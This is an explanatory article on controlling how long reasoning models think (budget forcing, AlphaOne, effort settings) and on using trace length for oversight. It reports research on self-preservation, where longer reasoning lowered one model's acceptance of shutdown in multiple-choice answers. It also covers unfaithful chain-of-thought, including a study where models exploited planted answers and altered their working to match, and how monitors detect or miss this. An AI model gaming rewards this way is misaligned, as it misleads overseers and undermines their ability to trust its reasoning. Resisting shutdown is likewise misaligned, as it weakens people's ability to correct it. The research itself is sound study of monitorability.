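# Controlling how long a reasoning model thinks, and using the length of its reasoning for oversight

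## How a reasoning trace is produced and where its length can be changed

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers a question. The trace may include a plan, arithmetic, false starts and checks. In 2022, researchers showed that asking a model to write out its steps improved its answers to arithmetic and commonsense questions. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, to train its o1 models to write long traces without being asked. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, every frontier model now reasons, and OpenAI bills the trace as output.

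Long reasoning traces take more time and money to produce but sometimes lead to better answers, so engineers want to control their length. Length is also easy to observe, so it is tempting to treat it as a sign of how hard the model found a problem or whether it took a shortcut. Both controlling length and interpreting it depend on how the model produces the trace.

### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An ordinary piece of software, the sampler, picks one and appends it. The model then processes the longer sequence, and the cycle repeats. If $x$ is the question and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the output tokens, the model supplies

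$$P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

at each step $t$, and the probability of a whole output is the product of these terms.

The formula uses the earlier tokens regardless of how they were chosen. If software adds "wait" as the fiftieth token, the model computes the fifty-first just as it would if the sampler had chosen "wait". Reasoning models often recheck their work after writing "wait", so adding the word makes a recheck more likely.

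Even meaningless text inserted before the answer can affect it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put rows of dots or a plain count between the question and the answer slot of two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and tracked attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier positions. In one middle layer of DeepSeek V3, about 16% of the attention from the answer position normally went to the question. With dots, that fell to 3–4%, and 13–18% went to the dots, which were themselves drawing on the question. When the researchers transplanted the stored internal state at the dots from one problem into another, the donor problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of candidates. It became the actual output in only 13% of cases, so the dots only partly determine the answer.

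### Think, then answer

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek used a prompt template that instructed the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Training rewarded the model for using the reasoning tags, with the same weight as for a correct answer. The tag that closes the reasoning is the end-of-thinking token, which separates the thinking phase from the answering phase.

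Asked "What is 17 × 24?", a model might write in its thinking phase, "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 58, so the total is 398." This is wrong because 17 × 4 is 68. If the end-of-thinking token comes next, the answering phase will most likely give 398. If the next token is "wait", the trace may continue with "17 × 4 is 68, so the total is 408", which is correct. Words that tend to start a check or a change of approach are called transition tokens. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the places where DeepSeek's model reconsiders what it has written.

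Software can step into this little calculation at four points.

The easiest way to change the length of a trace is to ask for a short one in the prompt, though the model may think for longer than asked. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried prompts that set an upper limit in tokens, set an upper limit in steps of about 100 tokens each, or gave a general instruction to think for a short or a long time. Commercial services offer a similar control as an effort setting. *Exstill* lists a range from none to max for OpenAI's reasoning models, and low, high and max for the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

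Intervening when the next token is chosen gives firmer control, because the sampler can override the model's probabilities. It can set the probability of "wait" to zero, so the trace has to continue some other way after 398. It can also insert "wait" where the model gave the word almost no chance.

The end-of-thinking token can be inserted or blocked like any other token, but it switches the model from thinking to answering. Inserting it after "17 × 20 is 340" makes the model answer from half a calculation, which is called a forced answer. Blocking it after 398 makes the model keep writing. Muennighoff and colleagues use the term "budget forcing" for imposing a maximum or minimum length with this token.

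The last place where the length can be changed is the activations, the numbers the model computes internally to produce each token. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that finds directions in these numbers corresponding to reflection and backtracking. Shifting the activations along such a direction can change how often the model reconsiders, without inserting any words. According to the survey, this works best once the model has finished setting out the problem, and too strong a shift can return the model to its original behaviour.

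Any customer can write a prompt, but the other interventions generally require control of the system that runs the model, which is one reason the research relies heavily on open-weight models. An external controller is software that changes how long a model thinks by inserting, banning or replacing tokens, or by altering activations.

### What sets the length

If nobody intervenes, the trace ends when the sampler draws the end-of-thinking token. A model "decides" to stop only in this sense. Training determines how likely that token is at each position.

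Training can lengthen traces even when the reward doesn't depend on length. DeepSeek rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, for correct answers and for keeping to the format, but not for length. Its traces still grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, while its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its use of "wait" also rose sharply at one point. A higher output limit contributed to the longer traces. Partway through training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum output from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that both length and accuracy jumped at that step.

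Other developers deliberately train for length. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to do this: a hard cap, a target in the prompt, and a bonus for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem. Some developers target particular words. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for correct responses that shrinks in three tiers as words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm" accumulate, though mathematics and reasoning tasks in thinking mode are exempt. The frequency of "wait" therefore depends partly on how a model was trained, and a controller built around one model's use of such words may work poorly on another.

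An external controller overrides the stopping point in a single run without changing the model's weights. Anyone interpreting a trace's length needs to know whether a controller was running, because a trace that software cut off at 3,000 tokens gives little information about where the model would have stopped.

### Tokens, computation and effort

Counting the tokens in a trace is trivial. It is less obvious what the count measures.

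Each token requires one pass through the network, so a longer trace from a given model means more computation. Muennighoff and colleagues measure this computation in thinking tokens. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models do no deeper processing per token than their base models. If so, the gains from reasoning come from giving the model more text to build on.

The text of a reasoning trace does not always show what the model is computing. In experiments by Brauer and colleagues, adding filler text raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The researchers could also recover intermediate values from the internal state at the filler positions. Kimi K2.5, a later model with reasoning training, went from 31% to 46% on the same task when the researchers gave it an empty thinking phase followed by filler.

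*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that filler text did not help a large Qwen3 model on an arithmetic task but did help it count variables. With filler, the model never performed as well as it did with ordinary written reasoning. On multiplication, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of filler. Lists of animals or fruits drove it close to zero, apparently because the model abandoned its concise answer format. This matters when testing a controller, because an inserted word can shift accuracy for reasons that have little to do with thinking longer.

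Reasoning effort is how much of the trace the model needs to reach its result, which can be much less than the full trace. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, estimate it by cutting a trace at several points, forcing an answer at each, and checking how early the forced answers earn the reward. If a trace runs to 2,000 tokens but the model can already give its final answer after 100, effort is low. Wang and colleagues consider trace length an unreliable indicator of effort because a model can surround a shortcut with a lot of plausible reasoning.

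Providers' effort settings use the same word for a request made in advance, and the effect of that request is uncertain. *GTAGym* (2026), a benchmark of video-game tasks, compared the high and max settings of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models on 150 tasks. The max setting did not consistently improve accuracy or reduce the number of output tokens. This is weak evidence about the settings themselves, because each high setting had only one run and the comparison was not controlled, but it is a good reason not to treat the label as a measurement.

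### Faithfulness and monitorability

A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the answer. It is monitorable to the degree that a monitor (a person or another model) can use it to detect a given property of the model's behaviour.

Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers use stand-ins. Lewis-Lim and colleagues ask whether the trace helps other models to predict how the first model will answer a related question. If the predictors are right with frequency $a_{\text{no}}$ without the trace and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, the score is

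$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the trace delivers. Going from 60% to 70% scores 0.25. For monitorability they plant an influence in the input, such as a hint of the user's political views, and check whether a monitor that sees only the trace can tell when the influence changed the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) names the main ways to lose this property: the model reasons in a form that the monitor cannot read, or does not write the reasoning down at all.

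A reasoning trace can misrepresent how a model reached its answer and still help a monitor detect cheating. Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with the correct answer planted in the prompt, where it could pass for a problem number. One problem asks how many ways seven books can be arranged on a shelf under certain restrictions. In the trace, the model sets out a plausible method and concludes that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. The product is 96, but the planted answer was 48, and the model altered its working to match. The trace is therefore unfaithful about where the answer came from, but a monitor can still detect the error by redoing the multiplication. Without such an error, the monitor would have much less evidence. Wang and colleagues report that their monitor relied mostly on logical errors to spot cheating in mathematics.

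A monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reviewed some code and claimed that null characters inside a string would cause a buffer overflow. A jury of three OpenAI models saw the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer, and unanimously accepted the analysis. Human reviewers rejected it as technically wrong. Li and colleagues don't call the trace faithful, because the case shows only that the monitor made a mistake. In another of their tests, a prompt falsely claimed that an expert such as a "Stanford professor" endorsed a wrong option, and a monitor correctly identified whether the claim had swayed the answer in all 22 cases. A rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the test gives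 no evidence that the trace helped.

### Length as a setting and as a signal

Engineers control the length of a reasoning trace to save tokens or gain accuracy. Overseers use length as a signal, on the theory that a long trace suggests difficulty or doubt and that low effort suggests a shortcut. Researchers often evaluate such signals by AUROC, the probability that the signal ranks a random case with the property being detected above a random case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

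An unfaithful trace can undermine both length control and oversight. A controller acts mostly through the text, so if the check that follows an inserted "wait" has no bearing on the answer, the model generates more tokens and gives the same result. An overseer can mistake padding for useful reasoning. In the training runs of Wang and colleagues, trace length changed in much the same way for a model that was exploiting the planted answers and for one that was not. How well control and oversight work when the trace misreports where the answer came from is largely a question for experiments, and most controller experiments so far have used open models from 2025 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

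## Setting a minimum and a maximum: budget forcing

Budget forcing is about the simplest external controller that can both shorten and lengthen a trace. Muennighoff and colleagues published it in January 2025 together with s1-32B, a reasoning model they built by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. The user sets a ceiling, a floor or both, and software then follows these steps while the model writes:

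1. The software counts the thinking tokens.
2. When the count hits the ceiling, the software inserts the end-of-thinking token, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". The model has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far.
3. If the model tries to stop before it reaches the floor, the software blocks the end-of-thinking token and can append "Wait". The model continues from there.
4. Between the floor and the ceiling, the model can stop by itself.

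The minimum can be a number of tokens or a number of times the software blocks the model's attempts to stop reasoning. For their longest traces, Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the first two, four or six attempts.

The showcase example asks how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". s1-32B spells the word out letter by letter but leaves out one of the two adjacent r's, so it counts two. When it generates the end-of-thinking token, the software blocks the token and appends "Wait". The model then spells the word again, this time in full, and correctly counts three. Its answer attributes the first count to "a quick reading of the word", which is doubtful because the model had gone through the word letter by letter and missed one.

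### Scoring a controller

A controller can keep a trace within its limits and still be useless, so Muennighoff and colleagues score control separately from accuracy. Take $n$ test runs on one benchmark, ordered from the shortest to the longest. Run $i$ has a floor $L_i$ and a ceiling $U_i$, uses $t_i$ thinking tokens and reaches an accuracy of $p_i$. Control is the share of runs that stay within their limits:

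$$\text{Control} = \frac{\text{number of runs with } L_i \le t_i \le U_i}{n}$$

Scaling is the average slope between every pair of runs:

$$\text{Scaling} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{p_j - p_i}{t_j - t_i}$$

Performance is the best accuracy in any run:

$$\text{Performance} = \max_i \, p_i$$

Suppose an engineer tests a controller with ceilings of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. The traces are 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens long, and accuracy is 30%, 40% and 34%. Two of the three runs stay within their ceiling, so control is 67%. Accuracy rises by 10 points per thousand tokens from the first run to the second, falls by 2 from the second to the third, and rises by 1 from the first to the third. The average of 10, −2 and 1 is 3, so scaling is 3 points per thousand tokens. Performance is the highest accuracy, 40%.

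In this example, scaling is positive and performance is 40%, even though the longest traces did worse than the medium-length ones. A decline at the longest lengths does not lower either of a controller's scores much, and later experiments found such a decline.

### The results for s1

Budget forcing raised s1-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 correct answers out of 30. The gains flattened out by the sixth forced continuation, and blocking the end-of-thinking token too often sent the model into repetitive loops.

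A gain of two problems, measured with one deterministic run per setting, could easily be noise. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared s1-32B with a version trained on 59,000 examples, the two differed by one AIME problem, and the 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from −13 to +20 points.

Gains were smaller on the larger benchmarks. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. A ceiling of about 30,000 tokens, with no floor, raised MATH-500 from 92.6% to 93.0% and GPQA from 56.6% to 57.6%, because it made a model stuck in a loop give its best guess. Adding a floor, by forcing two continuations with "Wait", left MATH-500 at 93.0% and raised GPQA to 59.6%, about four more questions.

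The word added after the blocked token matters somewhat. With two continuations and no added word, accuracy fell to 90.2% on MATH-500 and 55.1% on GPQA. "Hmm" matched "Wait" on both benchmarks, and "Wait" beat "Hmm" and "Alternatively" by one problem on AIME.

Muennighoff and colleagues also compared budget forcing with other ways of controlling length on AIME 2024:

| Method | Control | Scaling | Performance |
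|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7% |
| Token limit in the prompt | 40% | −24 | 40.0% |
| Token limit in the prompt, plus budget forcing | 100% | 13 | 40.0% |
| Step limit in the prompt | 60% | 3 | 36.7% |
| Step limit in the prompt, plus budget forcing | 100% | 6 | 36.7% |
| General request to think briefly or at length | 50% | 25 | 36.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 100% | −35 | 40.0% |

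The prompts failed for different reasons. The model couldn't reliably count its own tokens, even after training for it. When given a limit in steps, it wrote a few long steps or many short ones, so the total length hardly changed. The general request has the steepest slope, but that slope was measured from only two runs. None of these methods scored above 40%, although s1-32B scores 50% with no length control.

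Rejection sampling means generating answers until one is short enough. It's impractical, since a limit of 3,500 tokens took 655 tries on average. With this method, accuracy fell as the permitted length increased. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that short traces tend to be those in which the model was on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. If so, short traces are short because the reasoning went well, and cutting a long trace to the same length wouldn't produce the same accuracy.

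The 100% control score for budget forcing follows almost directly from its design, because the software inserts the end-of-thinking token when the model reaches the maximum length. The method also relies on the model to stop reasoning when that token appears, but some models continue.

### Most of the curve comes from the ceiling

In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Guojun Wu separates the effect of limiting a model's reasoning from the effect of forcing it to continue, which can look like a single trend when plotted on one graph. Lowering the maximum length produced a clear relationship between length and accuracy in every model he tested, including models with no training on long traces. This happens because problems need solutions of different lengths, so each reduction cuts off some solutions that would have been correct. Appending "Wait" to make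 the model continue gave inconsistent results and a lot of repetition, and Wu found no quick fix.

*ThinkBit* (2026), a paper on compressing models, shows how a maximum affects accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open reasoning model from 2025, scored 74.2% on MATH-500 when forced to answer after 1,000 thinking tokens, 82.4% after 4,000 and 90.0% after 16,000. With no forced answer and room for 32,000 tokens, it scored 90.2%. The model reached much of its full accuracy within the first 1,000 tokens, and the next 15,000 added about 16 points.

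A maximum can also raise accuracy if a model has trouble finishing. One heavily compressed version of the same model scored 27.8% when left alone and 41.4% when forced to answer after 1,000 tokens. s1 showed the same effect on a much smaller scale, when forcing an answer got the model out of a loop.

The best ceiling depends on the problem. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) puts it at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 7,500 for the hardest. A single ceiling for all problems will therefore let the model waste tokens on some and cut its reasoning short on others.

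A limit on reasoning also doesn't cap the whole output, because the answer uses tokens too. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), AIME runs with a reasoning limit of 4,096 tokens used about 4,180 in total on average. The difference is small only because the researchers kept the answer short.

Researchers have also used ceilings as an experimental tool on models from 2026. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) compares forced answers from seven reasoning models, including GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with those that a separate model, Jev, gives after reading the same unfinished reasoning. At 1,500 tokens, Jev's answers were more accurate than the forced answers by an average of 2.9 points for the five models under a strict forced-answer procedure. For the other two, where the researchers closed the thinking phase instead, the gap was 7.2 points. Jev may have solved some problems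 itself, but the gap suggests that a forced answer can understate the progress a model has already made in its written reasoning.

### Thinking past the natural stopping point

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, raised the minimum much further than s1 did. They used three small models, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and three sets of mathematics problems: AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GSM-8K (grade-school word problems).

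Their first protocol blocks every attempt by the model to stop reasoning and appends "Wait". The experimenter varies only how many times this happens. The second protocol imposes an exact length, from 256 to 16,384 tokens, by repeatedly appending "Wait" until the trace reaches the target and then closing it.

Under the first protocol, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 82.2% on GSM-8K with its normal traces of about 385 tokens. Accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens and then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. The same rise and fall appeared across the three models and the three benchmarks. Accuracy also declined at large budgets under the exact-length protocol.

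One sample trace shows how forcing a model to think longer can make its answer worse. Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. The model normally gives the correct answer, a profit of $70,000. It still gives that answer after 5,000 tokens of forced thinking, but after 12,000 it answers that Josh lost $10,000.

Some failures in these experiments come from interruption rather than faulty reasoning. Asked to simplify $\sqrt{242}$, the model correctly gave $11\sqrt{2}$ at 256 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, it was factoring the number again and had just written "242 = 2 *" when the software closed the trace, and it answered 2. An exact budget forces the model to continue and then interrupts it at an arbitrary point, so the exact-length results mix errors from overthinking with errors from interruption. The first protocol avoids this problem unless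 the trace reaches the model's overall limit, so it provides better evidence.

Forced thinking helps even less outside mathematics. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025) inserted a single "wait" when models tried to stop. They tested eight models from the Qwen3 and Cogito families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, under two ceilings and scored the translations in four ways. Of the 64 scores, 55 went down. Asking a model to revise its own finished translation worked much better. For models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, revising with 500 or 1,000 thinking tokens consistently improved on the first draft. A second look can evidently help a model if it has a clear task. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) also reports that longer reasoning can lower accuracy on questions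 that depend mainly on recalling facts.

*Reasoning Cache* (2026) applied repeated continuations to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and found modest gains in mathematics but losses on FrontierScience, a science benchmark. The answer rarely changed after the first few turns. The researchers attribute this to the prompts, because a text in which the model has already given its answer and then repeatedly writes "Wait" is unlike anything in its training data. They got better results by having the model continue from a summary of its earlier reasoning. AlphaOne, a later controller whose developers compared it with s1, changes the timing of the interruptions.

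If strange text is the cause, naturally long traces should be more accurate than forced ones. *When More Thinking Hurts* compares the two for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Between 8,000 and 10,000 tokens, accuracy was 52.1% for natural traces and 52.4% for forced ones. Between 12,000 and 16,000, it was 47.3% and 48.2%. The paper concludes that overthinking is not an artefact of budget forcing. The comparison doesn't establish this, because models naturally write long traces on problems they find hard, where accuracy would be low anyway, so the two kinds of trace could have similar accuracy for different reasons.

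All these experiments on forced continuation used models from 2025, so they leave open how a stronger model from 2026 would respond.

### Is the early gain an illusion?

Ghosal and colleagues argue that accuracy rises and then falls because forced thinking spreads the model's answers out without centering them any closer to the correct one. Similarly, an archer who always aims to the left of the target will hit it more often with a slightly unsteady hand, but less often if the hand shakes too much.

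In their simple model, answers lie on a line and follow a normal distribution with variance $v$. The reward is a bell curve with standard deviation $w$, the width of the target, and its centre lies at a distance $d$ from the average answer. The expected reward is

$$\frac{e^{-d^2/(2(v+w^2))}}{\sqrt{2\pi(v+w^2)}}.$$

More variance in the answers makes the exponential term larger, because more of them land near the target, but it also makes the square root in the denominator larger, which lowers the reward because the answers are more spread out. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $v = d^2 - w^2$, where $d$ is how far off the aim is and $w$ is the width of the target. With a target of width 1 and an aim that is off by 3, the best variance is 8. The expected reward is then 0.081, compared with 0.004 with no variance and 0.038 at a variance of 100. If the aim is off by less than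 the width of the target, extra variance only lowers the reward.

To test this on a real model, Ghosal and colleagues measured entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and increases as its answers become more varied. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12 as accuracy rose by 1.5 points. Entropy then rose to 3.0 as accuracy fell to 78.3%.

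The later decline fits the theory well enough, but the claim that the early gain is an illusion is harder to accept. Average accuracy is the chance of getting a right answer, so a user who gets 87 correct answers instead of 82 has gained something, whatever the mechanism. The entropy figures are also suspiciously high. A model that is right 78% of the time could reach an entropy of 3.0 through different answers alone only if its wrong answers were spread over more than a thousand values per problem, so the measure probably picks up differences in wording too.

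Ghosal and colleagues propose a remedy that suggests another explanation. They split the token budget among several independent traces and take the most common answer. On GSM-8K with a budget of about 16,000 tokens, this raised the small model's accuracy by about 10 points over normal thinking, while repeated "Wait" lowered it by about 12. Voting can help only if the most common answer is usually right. The model therefore already tended toward the right answer on most problems, and the first "Wait" may have corrected some traces that had gone wrong, as in the raspberry example.

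Muennighoff and colleagues reported that one long trace beats voting, but they compared s1-32B with votes from the original Qwen model, which lacked s1-32B's reasoning training. When they ran a guided search over several traces from s1-32B itself, the search did better than one long trace. If extra tokens are available, several separate attempts seem a better use of them than a high minimum reasoning length.

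### Learning a better "Wait"

Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, replaced the ordinary word "Wait" with a new token whose meaning the model learns. They started from the internal representation of "Wait" and adjusted it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and the right answer format, while keeping all other weights frozen. The budget-forcing procedure was the same as before, and the models were the three that Ghosal and colleagues used.

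On a corrected version of GSM-8K, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 88.8% without budget forcing. With up to three continuations, it scored 91.7% using "Wait" and 94.9% using the learned token. On the AIME problems, neither "Wait" nor the learned token helped the two Qwen-based models much.

Part of the learned token's apparent benefit came from answers that were easier to grade. A simple script that looks for the answer in a box gave the smallest model 66.0% without budget forcing, 62.9% with "Wait" and 80.9% with the learned token. When another language model checked the answers that the script couldn't read, the scores rose to 78.1%, 80.1% and 83.7%. The learned token's advantage over no budget forcing shrank from almost 15 points to less than 6, and "Wait" went from lowering the score by about 3 points to raising it by 2. A difference of a few points for or against budget forcing could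 therefore depend on the grading method.

Some improvement remains under the stricter grading. For the smallest model on GSM-8K, about 7% of cases changed from wrong to right when the token was added, while only 2–3% changed from right to wrong. More thinking does sometimes correct errors, at least after one to three continuations.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern known as inverse scaling. They tested nine models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM-8K. The decline that Ghosal and colleagues found on GSM-8K therefore probably came from using small models and repeatedly forcing them to keep reasoning, not from long reasoning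 in general.

Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways without blocking any tokens. In the controlled setup, they requested a certain amount of thinking. In the natural setup, they did not specify an amount, but generated five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

In the simplest task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probability puzzles or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4's accuracy was nearly perfect without extended reasoning, but with longer traces it fell to 85–90% when the distractors were mathematical and to about 80% when they were code. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was steady in the controlled setup but fell from 70% to 30% in the natural setup with five mathematical distractors. The distractors had little effect on o3, and with code its accuracy rose with longer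 reasoning in the controlled setup.

o3 had a different weakness. Gema and colleagues disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes, such as a version of the birthday problem that asks only how many rooms there are. o3 did badly when the paradox was easy to recognise and better when extra distractors obscured it, apparently because it then stopped applying the famous solution.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study correlated most strongly with the real grades, at 0.73. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. A few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, all three of these models were less accurate when their natural traces were longer, while the controlled results were mixed. The long traces contained much second-guessing.

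Each setup has a weakness as evidence about the effect of length. A prompt that asks a model to "think harder" may change more than the number of tokens. In the natural setup, confusion on one attempt may cause a model both to write more and to answer wrongly. Comparing responses to the same question rules out differences in difficulty, but not confusion on particular attempts. The evidence is strongest where both setups agree, as they do for Claude Opus 4 on the counting tasks.

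Gema and colleagues also examined safety-related answers, including responses to multiple-choice questions about how the model feels about being shut down. As reasoning got longer, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3, the share of answers that expressed no wish to survive rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 71–72%. Claude Sonnet 4 often added that its apparent preference might be simulated.

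This result is a reason to test models at several reasoning lengths, but only weak evidence that thinking makes models want to survive. The researchers singled out this task because its trend was clear, and most of the other safety tasks showed flat or noisy results. Answering a multiple-choice question about shutdown is also very different from resisting shutdown.

### Effort settings are mostly requests

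Customers of commercial services usually have to rely on the provider's effort setting. They can't tell from a label such as low, high or max whether the provider enforces a maximum reasoning length.

When we can see how a model's reasoning is controlled, we can tell whether a setting is a request or a limit. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning affects the way models interpret words such as "some" and "or", used both. For Qwen3, software enforced a hard limit by stopping the thinking phase at a fixed number of tokens, from 64 to 2,048. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, the effort level is a request. It changes the instructions the model receives, but the model can still write more or less than requested.

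In tests, the effort requested was only loosely related to the length of the reasoning, and even less to the quality of the output. Gema and colleagues found that larger requests led to longer traces, but the correlation was modest. Li, Ji and Tiedemann compared the low and high settings of Grok-3-Mini, a 2025 model from xAI, across their translation tasks. High effort changed the average score on a 100-point scale by −0.06 under one measure and +0.03 under another. The max settings that *GTAGym* tested on 2026 models didn't reliably help either.

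Qwen3's standard stop phrase mentions limited time, which might itself change the answer, so *Entertain, then Cancel* also tests a version that inserts only the closing tag. The paper bases its claims about the effect of reasoning length only on results from token limits, not on those from gpt-oss's effort levels.

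## Scheduling when the model slows down: AlphaOne

Budget forcing acts only at the end of a trace, when the model reaches a maximum or stops before a minimum. AlphaOne is an external controller that acts from the first paragraph. It inserts "wait" often at first and less often as the trace grows, then pushes the model toward an answer after a set length. *AlphaOne* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the controller raised the accuracy of three open models by about 5 points on average and shortened their output.

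Zhang and colleagues call the text after a transition token "slow thinking" and the rest "fast thinking", borrowing the terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They treat reasoning as progress from 0 to 1 and assume that slow thinking makes less progress per token. They concede that nobody can measure this progress exactly, so the terms describe the method without explaining why it should work.

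### How it works

1. The experimenter runs the unmodified model on ten questions from the benchmark and averages the length of its thinking phase. Call this average $N$.
2. The experimenter picks a multiplier $\alpha$, which is 1.4 in the main experiments. The switch point is $T = \alpha N$.
3. Before $T$, each time the model writes a paragraph break, the software appends "wait" with probability $S(t)$, where $t$ is the number of tokens so far.
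4. After $T$, the software adds no more "wait"s. Whenever the model writes one itself, the software replaces it with the end-of-thinking token.

Suppose the ten questions give an average of 4,000 tokens, which puts the switch point at token 5,600. In the standard schedule, $S(t)$ falls in a straight line from 1 at the start to 0 at the switch point, so the probability is 0.75 at token 1,400 and 0.25 at token 4,200. If the model writes a paragraph break every 100 tokens, it passes 56 breaks before the switch, and the software inserts "wait" at about 28 of them, usually between 22 and 34. If the model then writes "wait" at token 5,700, the software replaces it with the end-of-thinking token.

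In one of the paper's sample problems, a chemist has three bottles holding 40, 50 and 50 grams of liquid, with 10%, 20% and 30% acid. She takes some from each to make 60 grams of a 25% mixture and pours the rest together. The bottles hold 29 grams of acid in total and the mixture takes 15, so the remaining 80 grams of liquid contain 14 grams of acid, or 17.5%. Without AlphaOne, the smallest model answered 18.75%. With it, the model began three paragraphs near the start of its trace with "Wait", reread the question in each, and answered correctly. A very early "wait" can prompt little besides rereading, since the model has no work to check yet.

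Extra checks don't always help. On another problem, which asks for a coefficient in the expansion of tan(2023x), the model recalled the right kind of formula and wrote "wait" more than once, but still answered 1 instead of −1.

Thinking can end before or after the switch point $T$. No step prevents the model from finishing earlier, and a trace that contains no "wait" after $T$ can continue until the model ends it. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer Qwen, the average output including the answer was shorter than the switch point on all six benchmarks, which contradicts the paper's description of the thinking phase as scaled by "at least" $\alpha$. On AMC23, a set of 40 problems from an American high-school contest, the switch point was 2,974 tokens and the average output was 2,286. Some of these traces, and probably most, ended before step 4 could take effect.

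### Four schedules

Zhang and colleagues tested four forms of $S(t)$:

- Constant: $S(t) = p$, so the chance of a "wait" stays the same until the switch.
- Linear increase: $S(t) = t/T$, so "wait" starts out rare and becomes frequent.
- Exponential anneal: $S(t) = e^{-\gamma t}$ with $\gamma = 0.3$, a steep drop from 1.
- Linear anneal: $S(t) = 1 - t/T$, the standard schedule.

AlphaOne compares the schedules on AMC23 and on 675 competition problems from OlympiadBench, using 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Linear anneal did best in all four comparisons, with gains of 12.5 and 7.5 points on AMC23 and 6.7 and 5.3 points on OlympiadBench. The paper concludes that models should think slowly first and fast later, the reverse of the order it attributes to people.

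Linear increase and linear anneal make a good pair for testing this because they differ only in timing. In the example above, both insert about 28 "wait"s if the trace reaches the switch point. But linear increase puts the densest run of "wait"s just before the switch, when the model has to stop rechecking. It may therefore do worse because it makes the trace hard to end, not because late checks are less useful than early ones.

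The exponential schedule is harder to interpret because the unit of $t$ is unclear. The paper defines $t$ as a count of tokens. With $\gamma = 0.3$, the probability of inserting "wait" would then fall to 5% after ten tokens and to about one in ten trillion after a hundred, so the software would almost never insert anything. If $t$ counts paragraph breaks, the schedule inserts three or four "wait"s, nearly all within the first ten paragraphs. That seems more plausible, but then the exponential schedule would differ from linear anneal in the number of insertions as well as their timing. The instructions in the AlphaOne code repository list scripts only for the linear schedule, so they don't show which unit the exponential schedule uses.

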